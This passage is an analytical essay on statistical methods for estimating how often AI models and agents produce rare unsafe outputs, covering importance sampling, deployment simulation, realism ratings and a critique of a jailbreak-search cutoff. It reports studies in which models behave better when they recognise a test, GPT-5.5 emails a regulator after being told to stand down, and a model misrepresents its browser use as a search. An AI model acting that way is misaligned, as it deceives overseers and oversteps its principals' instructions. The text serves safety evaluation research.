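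The 10- to 20-fold saving is far smaller than the 10,000-fold saving in the idealized example, partly because real proposals do not reproduce the agent's exact mix of unsafe outputs. The comparison also stopped at 10,000 plain samples, so it could not have shown a much larger saving.

That limit matters even more for accuracy. At a rate of 10⁻⁴, 10,000 samples contain one harmful answer on average and none 37% of the time. Even if ten of the 10,000 answers are harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that estimates from plain sampling are less reliable at very low rates. They also excluded requests for which plain sampling produced no harmful answers, so the comparison could include the rarest cases only when plain sampling happened to produce one.

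Yet their estimates go much lower. For one request to Phi-4, they list a rate of 5 × 10⁻¹². At that rate, it would take about 20 trillion plain samples to see the model comply 100 times. For the same request to Qwen2.5 7B, they list zero. The comparison supports the method down to about 10⁻⁴. Estimates many orders of magnitude below that depend on the proposal having found the main ways the model could comply.

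### Longer runs and rarer events

None of these experiments involved an agent. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns, in which the weight is the product of the ratios for all the model's turns, but they did not test it. When the formula is applied to an agent, the unknown probabilities of the environment's responses appear in both P and Q and cancel if the tester uses the same environment for the proposal as for the target. The tester then needs only the token probabilities of the two models. The difficulty is that every extra turn adds more ratios to the product.

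Researchers can check much lower rates if the behavior is simple enough. Yang and colleagues tested whether a particular token appears anywhere in a short text. They could calculate accurate reference values from the model's next-token probabilities, without waiting for the token to appear. At each position in a sampled text, they recorded the probability that the token would appear there for the first time, and added up these probabilities. Even for the rarest events, the reference values had a relative error of about 1%.

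Their method trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for departing from the original. The penalty increases when the effective sample size falls too low. They tested more than 300 events, including some as rare as one in a billion. For single-token events with rates between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even after counting the compute used for training. With 128 draws per estimate on GPT-2 Small, 95% of the estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ were within a factor of about 16 of the truth on average.

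An error of that size is tolerable for telling whether a failure will happen once a year or 1,000 times a day, but not for comparing two models with similar rates. The tests show that importance sampling can work for probabilities of one in a billion, but the conditions were favorable. The models were small, the texts were at most 50 tokens long, and the appearance of one token is much easier to define than an unsafe action.

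*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids a separate proposal. Its method generates many partial responses with the original model and gives each an equal share of the total probability. At set points, it groups the responses by how likely they seem to lead to the behavior. It then copies responses in the promising groups and drops some from the others, keeping each group's total share unchanged.

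For example, suppose that after 20 tokens, 98 of 100 partial responses look like refusals and two look like compliance. The method could continue with 50 of each. Each refusal would then have a weight of 0.98 ÷ 50 = 0.0196, and each compliant response would have a weight of 0.02 ÷ 50 = 0.0004. If five of the compliant responses and none of the refusals were harmful, the estimated probability of a harmful response would be 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002.

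The original model writes every token, so the weights contain no ratios between models. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the responses are grouped. If the tester later changes the definition of harm, they can judge the same samples again, whereas a proposal built for the old definition may miss the new behavior. But a poor grouping wastes effort and doesn't help with failures that show no early signs. For an agent, the tester would also have to copy the environment mid-run, which is easy with a simulated file system but impossible with a live website.

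Parulekar and Liu similarly break a rare event into more common stages, each conditional on reaching the one before. For example, an event with a rate of one in a million might consist of six stages that each have a rate of one in ten. They applied this idea, known as multilevel splitting, to the internal activations of three very small models in ARC's setting. Their method had less bias than the best earlier method for two of the models and about the same for the third. But the earlier method tended to overestimate, and it could score better when underestimates were penalized heavily. A tester deciding whether to release an agent may have good reason to prefer overestimates.

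*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses Markov chain sampling, which moves through possible texts one change at a time. Each step cuts the current text at some point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favors extreme scores. Gradually increasing this preference moves the chain from ordinary texts to rare ones. A final calculation combines the samples and corrects for the preference.

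In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman and colleagues estimated how often a tiny model trained on children's stories produces text that is unusually hard to read. Their sampling chain reached probabilities many orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could with about the same number of generated tokens. Dorman (2026), in conference slides with the same title, reports a 100-million-fold improvement. But in some of the rarest ranges, doubling the number of steps changed the estimate by almost its full value, and Dorman and colleagues say only that such estimates are likely to be of the right order of magnitude.

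Readability also suits the method because it changes gradually. An agent either deletes a backup or doesn't, so the chain would have nothing to guide it toward deletion unless the tester found a score for how close a run came. Yang and colleagues tried the chain on events with known probabilities, and it never reached any rarer than about 10⁻⁵.

### Extrapolating from common cases to rare ones

A tester can also use a less-safe variant without importance weights. The tester blends the variant's predictions with the original model's in different proportions, measures the rate in the blends where the behavior is common, and extrapolates to the original model. If the rate falls from 10% to 1% to 0.1% as the original's share rises in equal steps, extending the trend by two more steps would suggest a rate of 0.001%.

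This method takes few runs and avoids erratic weights, but the estimate depends on the assumption that the trend continues. It also fails if the two models misbehave in different ways. If the variant deletes backups with command A and the original mostly uses command B, the blends will show how quickly A becomes rare but may provide little information about B. Importance sampling can also miss B, but if a run does use B, the tester can notice its large weight. A fitted line provides no such warning.

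Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate across prompts instead. They start with the elicitation probability of each prompt, which is the behavior probability for that prompt. If a deployment receives n prompts with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and answers each once, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

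If a model responds once to each of 100,000 prompts, and each response independently has a 10⁻⁵ probability of showing a behavior, the chance that the behavior occurs at least once is 63%. In practice, a few prompts often account for much of the risk, and a small test set will probably not include the worst of them.

To forecast how bad the worst prompt will be, Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest in the test set. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, suggests that for many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a nearly straight line at the high end. They fit this line to the ten scores and extend it to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

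The test prompts asked Claude models for instructions for making dangerous substances. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test and deployment sizes, 72% were. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the line through the top ten scores.

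Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the instructions, because that probability is quick to compute. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this misses other wordings of the same information, so they also ran a smaller test that sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword. In that test, the forecasts of the worst prompt were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. But with 100 to 500 answers per prompt, the test could measure only fairly common failures, which are easier to forecast.

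Better estimates for each prompt could replace the fixed sentence. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate behavior rates for 7,725 requests. The rates for 30% of the requests predicted fairly well how likely the rest were to include a request above a given level of risk.

Such forecasts assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distributions differ, and they note that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often prompts drawn from a stated distribution cause twelve models to consume excessive resources. The estimates varied substantially with both the distribution and the model. An agent's failure rate therefore depends on the set of prompts it is given, and a tester cannot learn from the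 model's output probabilities which prompts its users will write.

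## The case for judging realism from outside the model

Prompts are only part of what a tester fixes before an agent starts work. The tester also chooses the tools, the files and messages that the agent will find, and the decoding settings. A sequence probability or behavior probability holds only under those choices. How often a behavior occurs in real use also depends on how often each situation arises:

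rate in use = Σ P(situation) × P(behavior | situation)

The sum covers every situation in which people use the agent. A tester can get the second factor from the model for any situation they can set up, but evidence for the first factor has to come from outside the model.

Some invented numbers for the office agent show why this matters.

| Situation | Share of sessions | Chance that the agent deletes the payroll backup | Deletions per million sessions |
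|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks the agent to free up disk space | 20% | 0.1% | 200 |
| A manager threatens to fire everyone unless the disk is empty in one minute | 0.01% | 50% | 50 |

The threat makes deletion 500 times as likely, so a likelihood budget would admit a deletion more readily after the threat. But the ordinary request causes four times as many deletions overall because it occurs far more often. People who judge realism from outside the model would first use ratings or records of real use to judge whether a situation could arise and how often. They would use the model's probabilities only to predict what the agent does next.

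### How much the conditions change the result

When Lin and colleagues changed only the decoding strategy, the share of harmful requests for which their search found jailbreaks in Llama 3.1 8B rose from 24% to over 90%.

Developers know their own decoding settings but not how users will word a request. Angell and colleagues found that wording matters even when users aren't trying to get past the model's training. They estimated the probability of a harmful answer for 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests, and the rewordings shifted it by orders of magnitude. If 24 wordings of a request each produce a harmful answer one time in 100,000 and the 25th does so one time in 100, the average rate is about one in 2,400, roughly 40 times the rate for a typical wording.

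Details of the environment that the prompt doesn't mention can matter just as much. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, studied command-line agents. They took tasks that an agent had solved and changed one condition the solution relied on, for example by making a folder read-only, but kept the instructions and grading the same. On one set of 140 tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84% to 53%. Some of that drop was inevitable, because the researchers kept only changes that defeated the original solution. They also measured task success, not safety. Still, an agent has to improvise when it meets an unexpected obstacle, and testers won't see how it responds unless their tests include one.

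Lin and colleagues' agent search treats the environment's responses as fixed, so its safety score applies only to the version of the environment that the testers built. If a simulated tool returns a message that no real tool would return, the agent's reaction may be highly probable but still be weak evidence about real use.

### Ratings by people and models

The simplest outside check is to show people trajectories and ask how realistic they look. In *ATBench*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this for a set of 1,000 synthetic trajectories, about half of them unsafe. They built the set to test programs that detect unsafe behavior, and a language model wrote the users' requests, the agent's actions and the tools' responses. Three graduate students with a background in agent safety each gave 50 ratings, from 1 for clearly unrealistic to 5 for realistic. The average rating was 4.09.

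The study used three raters, and their expertise matters more than their number. The set includes a lending decision and an update to a patient's record, and an underwriter or a nurse might notice problems that a computer scientist would miss. More ratings from similar people would not change the average much. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 1, the standard error for 150 independent ratings is only 0.08. The study also reports no ratings of real trajectories, so readers can't tell whether real ones would score 4.1 or 4.9. A better study would recruit people who do the work in question and mix real trajectories in with the synthetic ones.

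A second objection is that synthetic cases may each look realistic but be unrepresentative as a group. In the ATBench study, Li and colleagues accept this and warn against assuming that their trajectories have the same distribution as those of deployed agents. They note, for example, that their simulated users tend to put all the background into one message, whereas real users may write less and add details later. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found larger problems with users simulated by language models. These simulated users made agents look worse than they were at hard tasks and better than they were at moderately difficult ones, and they exposed different failures than human users did.

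Some evidence favors synthetic cases. ATBench reports that a small model's accuracy at judging safety in records of real agent interactions rose from 81.0% to 87.6% after it was trained on 2,000 more of the paper's synthetic trajectories. The synthetic trajectories must therefore share some features with real unsafe behavior, though this doesn't show how often such behavior occurs.

A single realism rating also mixes up two questions: whether a situation could happen, and how well the tester has staged it. A full disk is a common problem, but a tester might simulate it with an error message that no operating system produces. Singh and colleagues therefore had a model, GPT-5.5, score the two separately. Their rubric runs from 1 to 5, and these are its lowest, middle and highest levels in outline:

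| Score | Could the condition occur? | How faithful is the staging? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Implausible, or found only in tests | Incoherent or unlike the real condition |
| 3 | Plausible in some deployments | Simplified, but keeps the main effect |
| 5 | A known failure in real systems | Nearly identical to the real mechanism |

The judge received the agent's instructions, a description of the change and the altered files, but not the solution or the grading tests. It had to give evidence before each score. Across 345 changed tasks, the average score was 3.77 for whether the condition could occur and 4.44 for its staging. The staging was usually convincing, but more than a quarter of the conditions scored 3 or below for plausibility.

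These scores are easy to produce but hard to check. GPT-5.5 judged each case only once, and it had also devised and built the changes, so it could easily overlook the same problems as a judge that it had overlooked when making them. Singh and colleagues used the scores only to describe tasks and balance the final sets, not to accept or reject them. A high plausibility score also doesn't show how common a failure is, since a well-documented failure may affect one server in ten or one in a million.

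Model judges may also rate a transcript as realistic because its writing style resembles real use, regardless of the situation. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had six models judge whether real conversations between users and agents came from tests. All six rated the conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent the least test-like. The choice of agent model explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, though it should have explained none because all the conversations were real. The models' writing style accounted for more of this effect than the users' tasks did. The researchers recommend comparing test transcripts with real ones from the same model family, so that a difference in style is not mistaken for a difference in realism.

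### Starting from real usage

A tester can start with a real situation instead of inventing one and asking whether it looks real. *LURE* (Ivanov and Africa, 2026) replays realistic records of agents at work and adds a test prompt at the end. For example, an agent might see a long, ordinary coding session before a request that tests whether it will sabotage safety research. Ivanov and Africa found these tests substantially harder to distinguish from real use than widely used benchmarks or model-written tests. But the tester still writes the final request, so the method doesn't show how often a user would make it.

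OpenAI's deployment simulation leaves the user's request unchanged too. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take a random sample of recent conversations with a released model, after software has removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehavior, and a grading model counts the known kinds. The share of replies that show a given misbehavior is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the model is released, the researchers run the same graders on real traffic to check the forecasts.

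This is the probability of the behavior, averaged over situations users actually created, so it estimates both factors in the formula together. It doesn't require token probabilities or a cutoff. Ratings can't provide the same check against what happens later.

The researchers tested the method on releases in the GPT-5 series, using 20 categories of misbehavior such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. Over three releases, the logarithms of the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the forecast direction was correct 84% of the time. For forbidden content, it was correct 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused problems before.

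For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, because many rates had barely changed. Among the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about, the forecasts were more accurate than that assumption on 8.

The largest forecasting error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and later observed 35.2. To find out why, they had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment, which ruled out any change in what users were asking. Most of the largest errors remained. The simulated environment differed from the real one, and they calculate that with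 a perfect copy the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Differences in the software around the model therefore caused more of the forecasting error than changes in its users did.

For agents, the environment is harder to reproduce, because a session may contain hundreds of tool calls that read or change files. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Another model then compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. Guessing would produce the wrong answer 50% of the time. With these resources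 available to the simulator, the judging model picked the simulated continuation 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6%.

Most outsiders cannot get private records like these. As a substitute, the researchers tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Old public records are therefore of some use for chat, but the comparison did not cover agents.

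Past usage is weakest as a guide to rare events, which even a simulation of a million conversations can miss. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for it afterward. A tester could also take situations from real use and apply importance sampling, which makes the same kind of correction, to the agent's replies in each one. Neither remedy helps if a new agent has abilities or tools that earlier users never had, since no old conversation calls for them. Testers still need to invent situations that do and judge their plausibility some other way.

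### Scoring actions with a model of human choices

A probability can also come from a model trained on what people do instead of on text. In *Mini-Psych-Agent*, Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this for 25 psychological tasks, including gambling games and memory tests. For each task, they trained a small neural network on human participants' records to predict a person's next choice from everything that had happened so far. They then had language model agents do the tasks and used the networks to calculate how likely a person would have been to make each of the agents' choices.

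The score is the average log-probability per decision, where each probability depends on the agent's own history. Like an agent's sequence probability, it leaves out the probability of what the environment does, so an agent doesn't lose points because a slot machine happened to pay out. But a sensible reaction to a nearly impossible event can also score well, so a tester would still have to judge separately whether the events were realistic.

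Cao and colleagues warn that a high score shows compatibility with the human model, and doesn't show that the agent's choices have the same distribution as people's. On average, the score per decision is

average score = −(entropy of the agent's choices) − (divergence from the human model)

The divergence is zero when the agent's choice probabilities match the human model's. An agent can therefore raise its score by becoming more like people or just by becoming more predictable. Suppose people choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. An agent that does the same has an average score of −0.61. An agent that always chooses A scores higher, at −0.36, although people do not behave that way.

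In one experiment, a memory test, participants had to say whether each letter matched one shown several steps earlier, and most did not match. Answering "no match" every time scored −0.249, above the human average of −0.458, even though it requires no memory. In another task, players chose among doors in a castle. GPT-5.6 Luna scored above the human reference when it could see its full history, but it repeated its previous first choice 95.8% of the time, compared with about 49.5% for runs generated by the human model. Cao and colleagues also compare patterns over whole runs and report the divergence where they can estimate the agent's own action probabilities, and both checks detect repetition that raises the average score.

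To test what replay leaves out, they also compared agents acting freely in four tasks with agents that had to follow a history generated by the human model. In the forced runs, the agents would have chosen differently on 43 to 53% of decisions, so they were often reacting to a past they would not have created. Deployment simulation has a similar limitation because the new model writes only one reply in a conversation that an older model helped shape. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns, but an agent that changes files can drift further from the record with each action.

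Extending the method to office work would be difficult. Each psychological task had data from more than 500 people and usually offered only a few choices. An office agent can write almost any command, and a tester would need records of many people doing the same job. Even in the psychological tasks, agents reached situations that few or no participants had met, so the human model's probabilities there are extrapolations. Cao and colleagues suggest collecting human responses to those situations as a more direct test.

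### When the agent recognizes the test

If an agent behaves differently when it recognizes a test, its probabilities in a staged scenario describe how it behaves when tested. They may be exact and still be wrong about how it behaves in deployment. Neither a likelihood budget nor a better estimate of the behavior probability can correct this error.

Models are fairly good at recognizing tests when asked to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li and colleagues gave 12 models a mixture of test and real transcripts. In random pairs of one test and one real transcript, the test had the higher score for being a test between 76% and 89% of the time, depending on the model. But an agent in the middle of a task may not use this ability.

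There is also evidence that models behave differently when they recognize a test. *WARP*, a study of agents that browse the web, reports that adding an explicit sign of a test lowered the success rate of attacks by 10.9 percentage points on one benchmark, while an unrelated addition of the same length did not lower it. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a speaker describes an experiment in which a model's covert behavior increased after researchers removed its reasoning about being tested. In both cases the models behaved better when they had reason to suspect a test, so an obvious test would make them look safer than they are.

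Testers can reduce the problem by drawing on real usage. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labeled at least 98.9% of each group of traditional tests as tests, often because of cues such as exam-style questions, but only 5.38% of real conversations. For simulated deployment, in which a model continues conversations from real use, the rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations from its own deployment, while a new model tested before release has to continue an older model's conversations. *EvalDetectBench* found that traces of the original writer still affected the scores after researchers replaced up to nine messages at the end.

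*It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs* reports only modest gains from small edits to invented scenarios that Claude 3.7 Sonnet easily recognized as tests. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) used a more thorough method called critique refinement. One model runs the test by playing the user and simulating the tools. Before each move, a copy of the tested model points out what looks artificial in the draft, the first model revises it, and another copy of the tested model picks the most realistic version.

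They measured the effect with the realism win rate, which is how often a model picks the test as more realistic when it sees the test next to a real transcript. A rate of 50% would mean the model found the two equally realistic on average. Anthropic has argued for such paired comparisons because nobody knows how well calibrated models are when asked whether a single transcript is realistic.

| Tested model | Ordinary test | With critique refinement |
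|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Every model improved, but all still chose the real transcript most of the time. The tested model also wrote the criticism and made the final judgment, so part of the improvement may reflect its own preferences.

More realistic tests also drifted from what the testers had set out to examine and brought out different behavior. Sonnet 4.6 had tended to refuse blunt requests for harm, but it more often went along when the harm was hidden in routine work. GPT-5.5 showed concerning behavior less than it had in the ordinary tests, where much of that behavior consisted of drastic steps nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. GPT-5.5 took those steps when it found documented wrongdoing, was bluntly ordered to stand down and had no person to turn to. Ahlqvist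 and colleagues found that the more realistic tests never produced that combination. GPT-5.5's token probabilities could show how likely it was to send the email in that situation, but a tester would need evidence from real workplaces to learn how often the situation arises.

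## Does one sequence's probability show how common a behavior is?

A model like GPT-5.5 could word an email to a regulator in countless ways, each with its own sequence probability. Nearly all of these probabilities would be tiny, even if the model often sent such emails. How often it sends them depends on the combined probability of all the versions, so a cutoff applied to each version separately can exclude a common behavior.

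### Adding up the wordings

Suppose an office agent can delete the payroll backup by writing any one of 10³⁰ different texts, each with a probability of 10⁻³³. Any particular text is very unlikely to appear, but their total probability is 10³⁰ × 10⁻³³ = 10⁻³, so the agent deletes the backup in one run out of 1,000. If the agent can use either of two equally likely words in just 100 places, it can write 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, different texts.

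If a tester runs this agent 1,000 times and sees one deletion, counting runs gives an estimated deletion rate of one in 1,000. The probability of the one deletion text observed is 10⁻³³, which is a valid minimum for the deletion rate but too low by a factor of 10³⁰.

Researchers who measure a model's uncertainty about an answer have the same problem, because a model can phrase one answer in many ways. The method in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) groups sampled answers that mean the same thing and adds up their probabilities to get a probability for each meaning. But *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) notes that the sampled sequences may be a very small fraction of all the possible ones. The sum can be nearly complete for a one-word answer, but not for a run of several hundred tokens.

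Cooper and colleagues measured the effect for memorized text. In the *Great Gatsby* example, the exact continuation has a probability of 0.1431, and two near copies that differ by a few characters have probabilities of 0.1477 and 0.0671. The model therefore produces the passage or a near copy in at least about 36% of attempts. For some other passages, the exact text had a probability of zero under top-k sampling, while near copies added up to more than 0.85. Including near copies also raises the number of passages that count as memorized. With the same cutoff of 0.1%, 1.42% of a sample of Wikipedia passages were extractable from OLMo 2 32B as exact text, and 2.57% were when near copies counted too.

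Even these totals are minimums. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion texts differ from a 50-token passage in at most two tokens, so Cooper and colleagues searched only for the most probable ones. In one case, the search found about 89% of the total probability estimated from 10,000 samples. This works well for memorized passages because a few versions account for most of the probability. An unsafe action usually has no standard wording, so a search may find almost none of its total probability.

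Nazeri and colleagues searched Phi-4's possible answers to one request about explosives and found harmful ones with a combined probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Random sampling with the same computing budget produced no harmful answers, which put the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the rate of harmful answers at 26%. The true rate could be almost anywhere between those two figures.

They also treat an answer as harmful from the moment it becomes harmful, whatever follows. The probability of the text up to that point covers every possible ending, so they don't have to add up the endings. Similarly, once an agent has issued a command that permanently deletes a backup, a tester can stop there and ignore the many ways the agent might report the deletion. This shortcut doesn't help with the text before the command, which may include pages of reasoning.

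### What the baseline measures

Lin and colleagues' cutoff is a fraction ε of a baseline, Lₙ, which is the average probability of the first n tokens of the model's own responses. To work out this average, each opening x has to be weighted by how often it occurs. Its value is P(x), and so is its weight. If every response reaches n tokens, the baseline is therefore

Lₙ = Σ P(x) × P(x) = Σ P(x)²

(If only some responses reach n tokens, the sum is divided by the share that do.) The sum is the collision probability, the chance that two independent samples begin with the same n tokens. *UMPIRE* (Lau, Dao and colleagues, 2026) uses one minus this sum to measure a model's uncertainty, partly because improbable responses affect it less than they affect ordinary entropy. That helps when measuring uncertainty from a few samples, but it is a drawback in a cutoff because nearly all long responses are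 individually improbable.

Squaring gives the most probable openings far more influence than their frequency would. A general result called Jensen's inequality shows which way this pushes the baseline. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so

Lₙ ≥ exp(−Hₙ)

where Hₙ is the entropy of the first n tokens. A typical response has a probability of roughly exp(−Hₙ), so the baseline is at or above the typical response. The two are equal only if all openings are equally likely.

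The following calculation uses invented probabilities and doesn't come from Lin and colleagues' papers. At every step, the model chooses between one common token with a probability of 0.9 and ten rare tokens with a probability of 0.01 each. The sum of the squares for one step is 0.81 + 10 × 0.0001 = 0.811, so Lₙ = 0.811ⁿ. The entropy per step is 0.555 nats, so a typical response has a probability of about e^(−0.555n). With ε at 10⁻⁴, the results are:

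| Tokens | Baseline Lₙ | Cutoff | Typical response | Share of samples within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 93% |
| 50 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.7 × 10⁻¹³ | 25% |
| 100 | 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁵ | 2.4% |
| 200 | 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 6.4 × 10⁻²³ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁴⁹ | 0.015% |

The typical response falls below the cutoff at about 27 tokens. At 100 tokens, it contains ten rare tokens, but the cutoff allows at most four. The 97.6% of samples that the cutoff excludes are the model's ordinary output.

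The response made up entirely of common tokens explains most of this. At 100 tokens, it appears about once in 38,000 runs, yet it contributes 88% of the baseline. This also makes the baseline hard to estimate. A tester who drew 1,000 samples would have a 97% chance of missing that response, and would then almost always underestimate L₁₀₀. The estimated cutoff would be too low and let in more responses than the definition does, and how many more would depend on the sample size.

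The gap between the baseline and the typical response comes from unequal token probabilities, and it grows with length. If each step instead offered two equally likely tokens, all responses of a given length would have the same probability and be within budget, whatever that length. The gap also depends on the baseline being an average, so a cutoff based on the median response would behave differently.

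### Testing two claims about the cutoff

Lin and colleagues say that an ε of 10⁻⁴ covers jailbreaks that may appear once in 10,000 generations. This explanation doesn't fit the formula for a single response, and it doesn't describe the jailbreak rate correctly either. In the example with 100-token responses, suppose a response is a jailbreak whenever it has five or more rare tokens. The model would then produce jailbreaks in 97.6% of its runs, and every one would be outside the budget.

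The claim can also fail in the other direction. An ε that misses a behavior that happens nearly every time can still include a lone 100-token jailbreak just above the cutoff. That jailbreak would appear about once in 12 trillion runs, so it will never happen in practice.

They also claim that an organization could use the search to prove that no jailbreak has a probability above 10⁻⁶ for a given set of prompts. A fixed cutoff makes such a proof possible in principle. Adding tokens never raises a sequence's probability, so the search can safely drop any branch that falls below 10⁻⁶. The probabilities of all openings of a given length add up to at most one, so at most a million openings of each length can be above the cutoff.

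Such a proof would limit the probability of the most likely jailbreak, but an organization deciding whether to release a model needs a limit on the total probability of all jailbreaks. A 100-token response has a probability above 10⁻⁶ only if its tokens average more than 87%, and a 1,000-token response needs an average above 98.6%. In the worked example, no response longer than 131 tokens is above 10⁻⁶, so the statement would hold without any search. It would hold even if the model complied with every harmful request, provided its answers were longer than 131 tokens.

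A search can provide that limit if it also reports how much probability it left unresolved. Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that answers a request to list files. Their search examines every branch with a probability above 0.08. The remaining branches have a combined probability of 0.33, so the probability of a safe answer could be anywhere from 0.58 to 0.91. The range was about as wide in their toxic-language tests on real models.

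The length-adjusted cutoff, which BOA uses, weakens the proof further, because even a completed search can miss a jailbreak within the budget. The published algorithm applies the cutoff to each partial response as well as to the finished one, so it can discard a response that would have qualified once finished. This contradicts Lin and colleagues' claim that with enough time BOA would explore every sequence within the budget. In the worked example, a response that opens with three rare tokens has a probability of 10⁻⁶ at that point, below the three-token cutoff of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. If the next 47 tokens are all common, the finished response has a probability of 7 × 10⁻⁹, above the 50-token cutoff of 2.8 × 10⁻⁹, but BOA would have dropped it after the third token at the latest.

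### Short refusals and long failures

These errors matter more because the budget doesn't exclude safe and unsafe behavior equally. A refusal can be a single stock sentence, while an agent that carries out a harmful task may write hundreds of tokens and make many small choices.

Suppose an agent refuses a request in 90% of runs, always in the same 12 tokens. In the other 10%, it does what the user asked in 200 tokens, with choices like those in the worked example. The refusal is within budget, but only 0.015% of the unsafe runs are. The safety score, which compares safe and unsafe probability within the budget, is

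0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.00015) = 0.99998

The agent is unsafe in one run out of ten, but judging by the score, it would seem unsafe in only about one in 60,000. If the unsafe action were a short, fixed command and the safe behavior were long and varied, the score would be about 0.001 with the same percentages. The score can therefore change enormously depending on how wordy each kind of behavior is.

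The evidence that refusals are short is fairly good. Lin and colleagues report an average of about 23 tokens for Llama 3.1 8B and 12 for Llama 3.1 70B. The evidence that they are uniform is mixed. Wadhwa and colleagues examined two reasoning models' answers to requests for toxic text, in cases where the written reasoning had ended in a decision to refuse. The search could certify that at least 90% of the probability was on safe answers in only 45 of 103 cases for one model and 1 of 301 for the other. They explain that the refusals continued in many different wordings, each too improbable for the search to resolve. If refusals vary as much as harmful answers do, the budget excludes many of both and the bias is smaller.

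Decoding settings narrow the gap too. Lin and colleagues compute probabilities under the settings that each model normally uses, and many of those settings remove rare tokens or make them rarer. In the worked example, top-p sampling with p = 0.9 would leave only the common token, so every run would be identical and within budget. At temperature 0.6 without top-p, the common token's probability rises to about 99.4%, and the typical response exceeds the budget at about 260 tokens instead of 27. But defaults vary by model, and with Gemma 3 4B's temperature of 1 and p = 0.95, the typical response in the example would exceed the budget at about 50 tokens. Even a small gap per token can add up over an agent's run.

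Any unsafe trajectory the search finds still proves that the agent can behave that way. A defender of the budget can cite this, but it supports only the search and not the cutoff, because a tester could drop the budget and report every unsafe trajectory with its probability.

A tester could easily check how much ordinary behavior a budget excludes by sampling the agent a few hundred times and reporting what share of the runs was within budget at each length. Neither the single-response paper nor the agent paper reports this share. In the single-response experiments, BOA already starts each request by drawing up to ten ordinary samples and calculating their probabilities. If one of them is a jailbreak but its probability is below the cutoff, BOA doesn't count it and keeps searching. BOA can therefore report that it found no jailbreak even when the model complied with the harmful request under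 its normal settings.

### Grouping runs by outcome

A tester can avoid the problem of wordings by assigning each run to a group and measuring how often each group occurs. The simplest groups are outcomes. Here are some invented results from 100,000 runs of the office agent:

| What happened to the payroll backup | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent deleted the only copy | 40 |
| The agent copied it elsewhere, then deleted the original | 300 |
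| The agent moved it to a recoverable trash folder | 160 |
| The agent left it alone | 99,500 |

The agent permanently lost the data in 0.04% of runs, deleted the original file in 0.34% and removed it from its folder in 0.5%. All three figures are correct, although the largest is more than 12 times the smallest. The tester can't learn from the model's probabilities which outcome matters, and has to decide that before measuring its rate.

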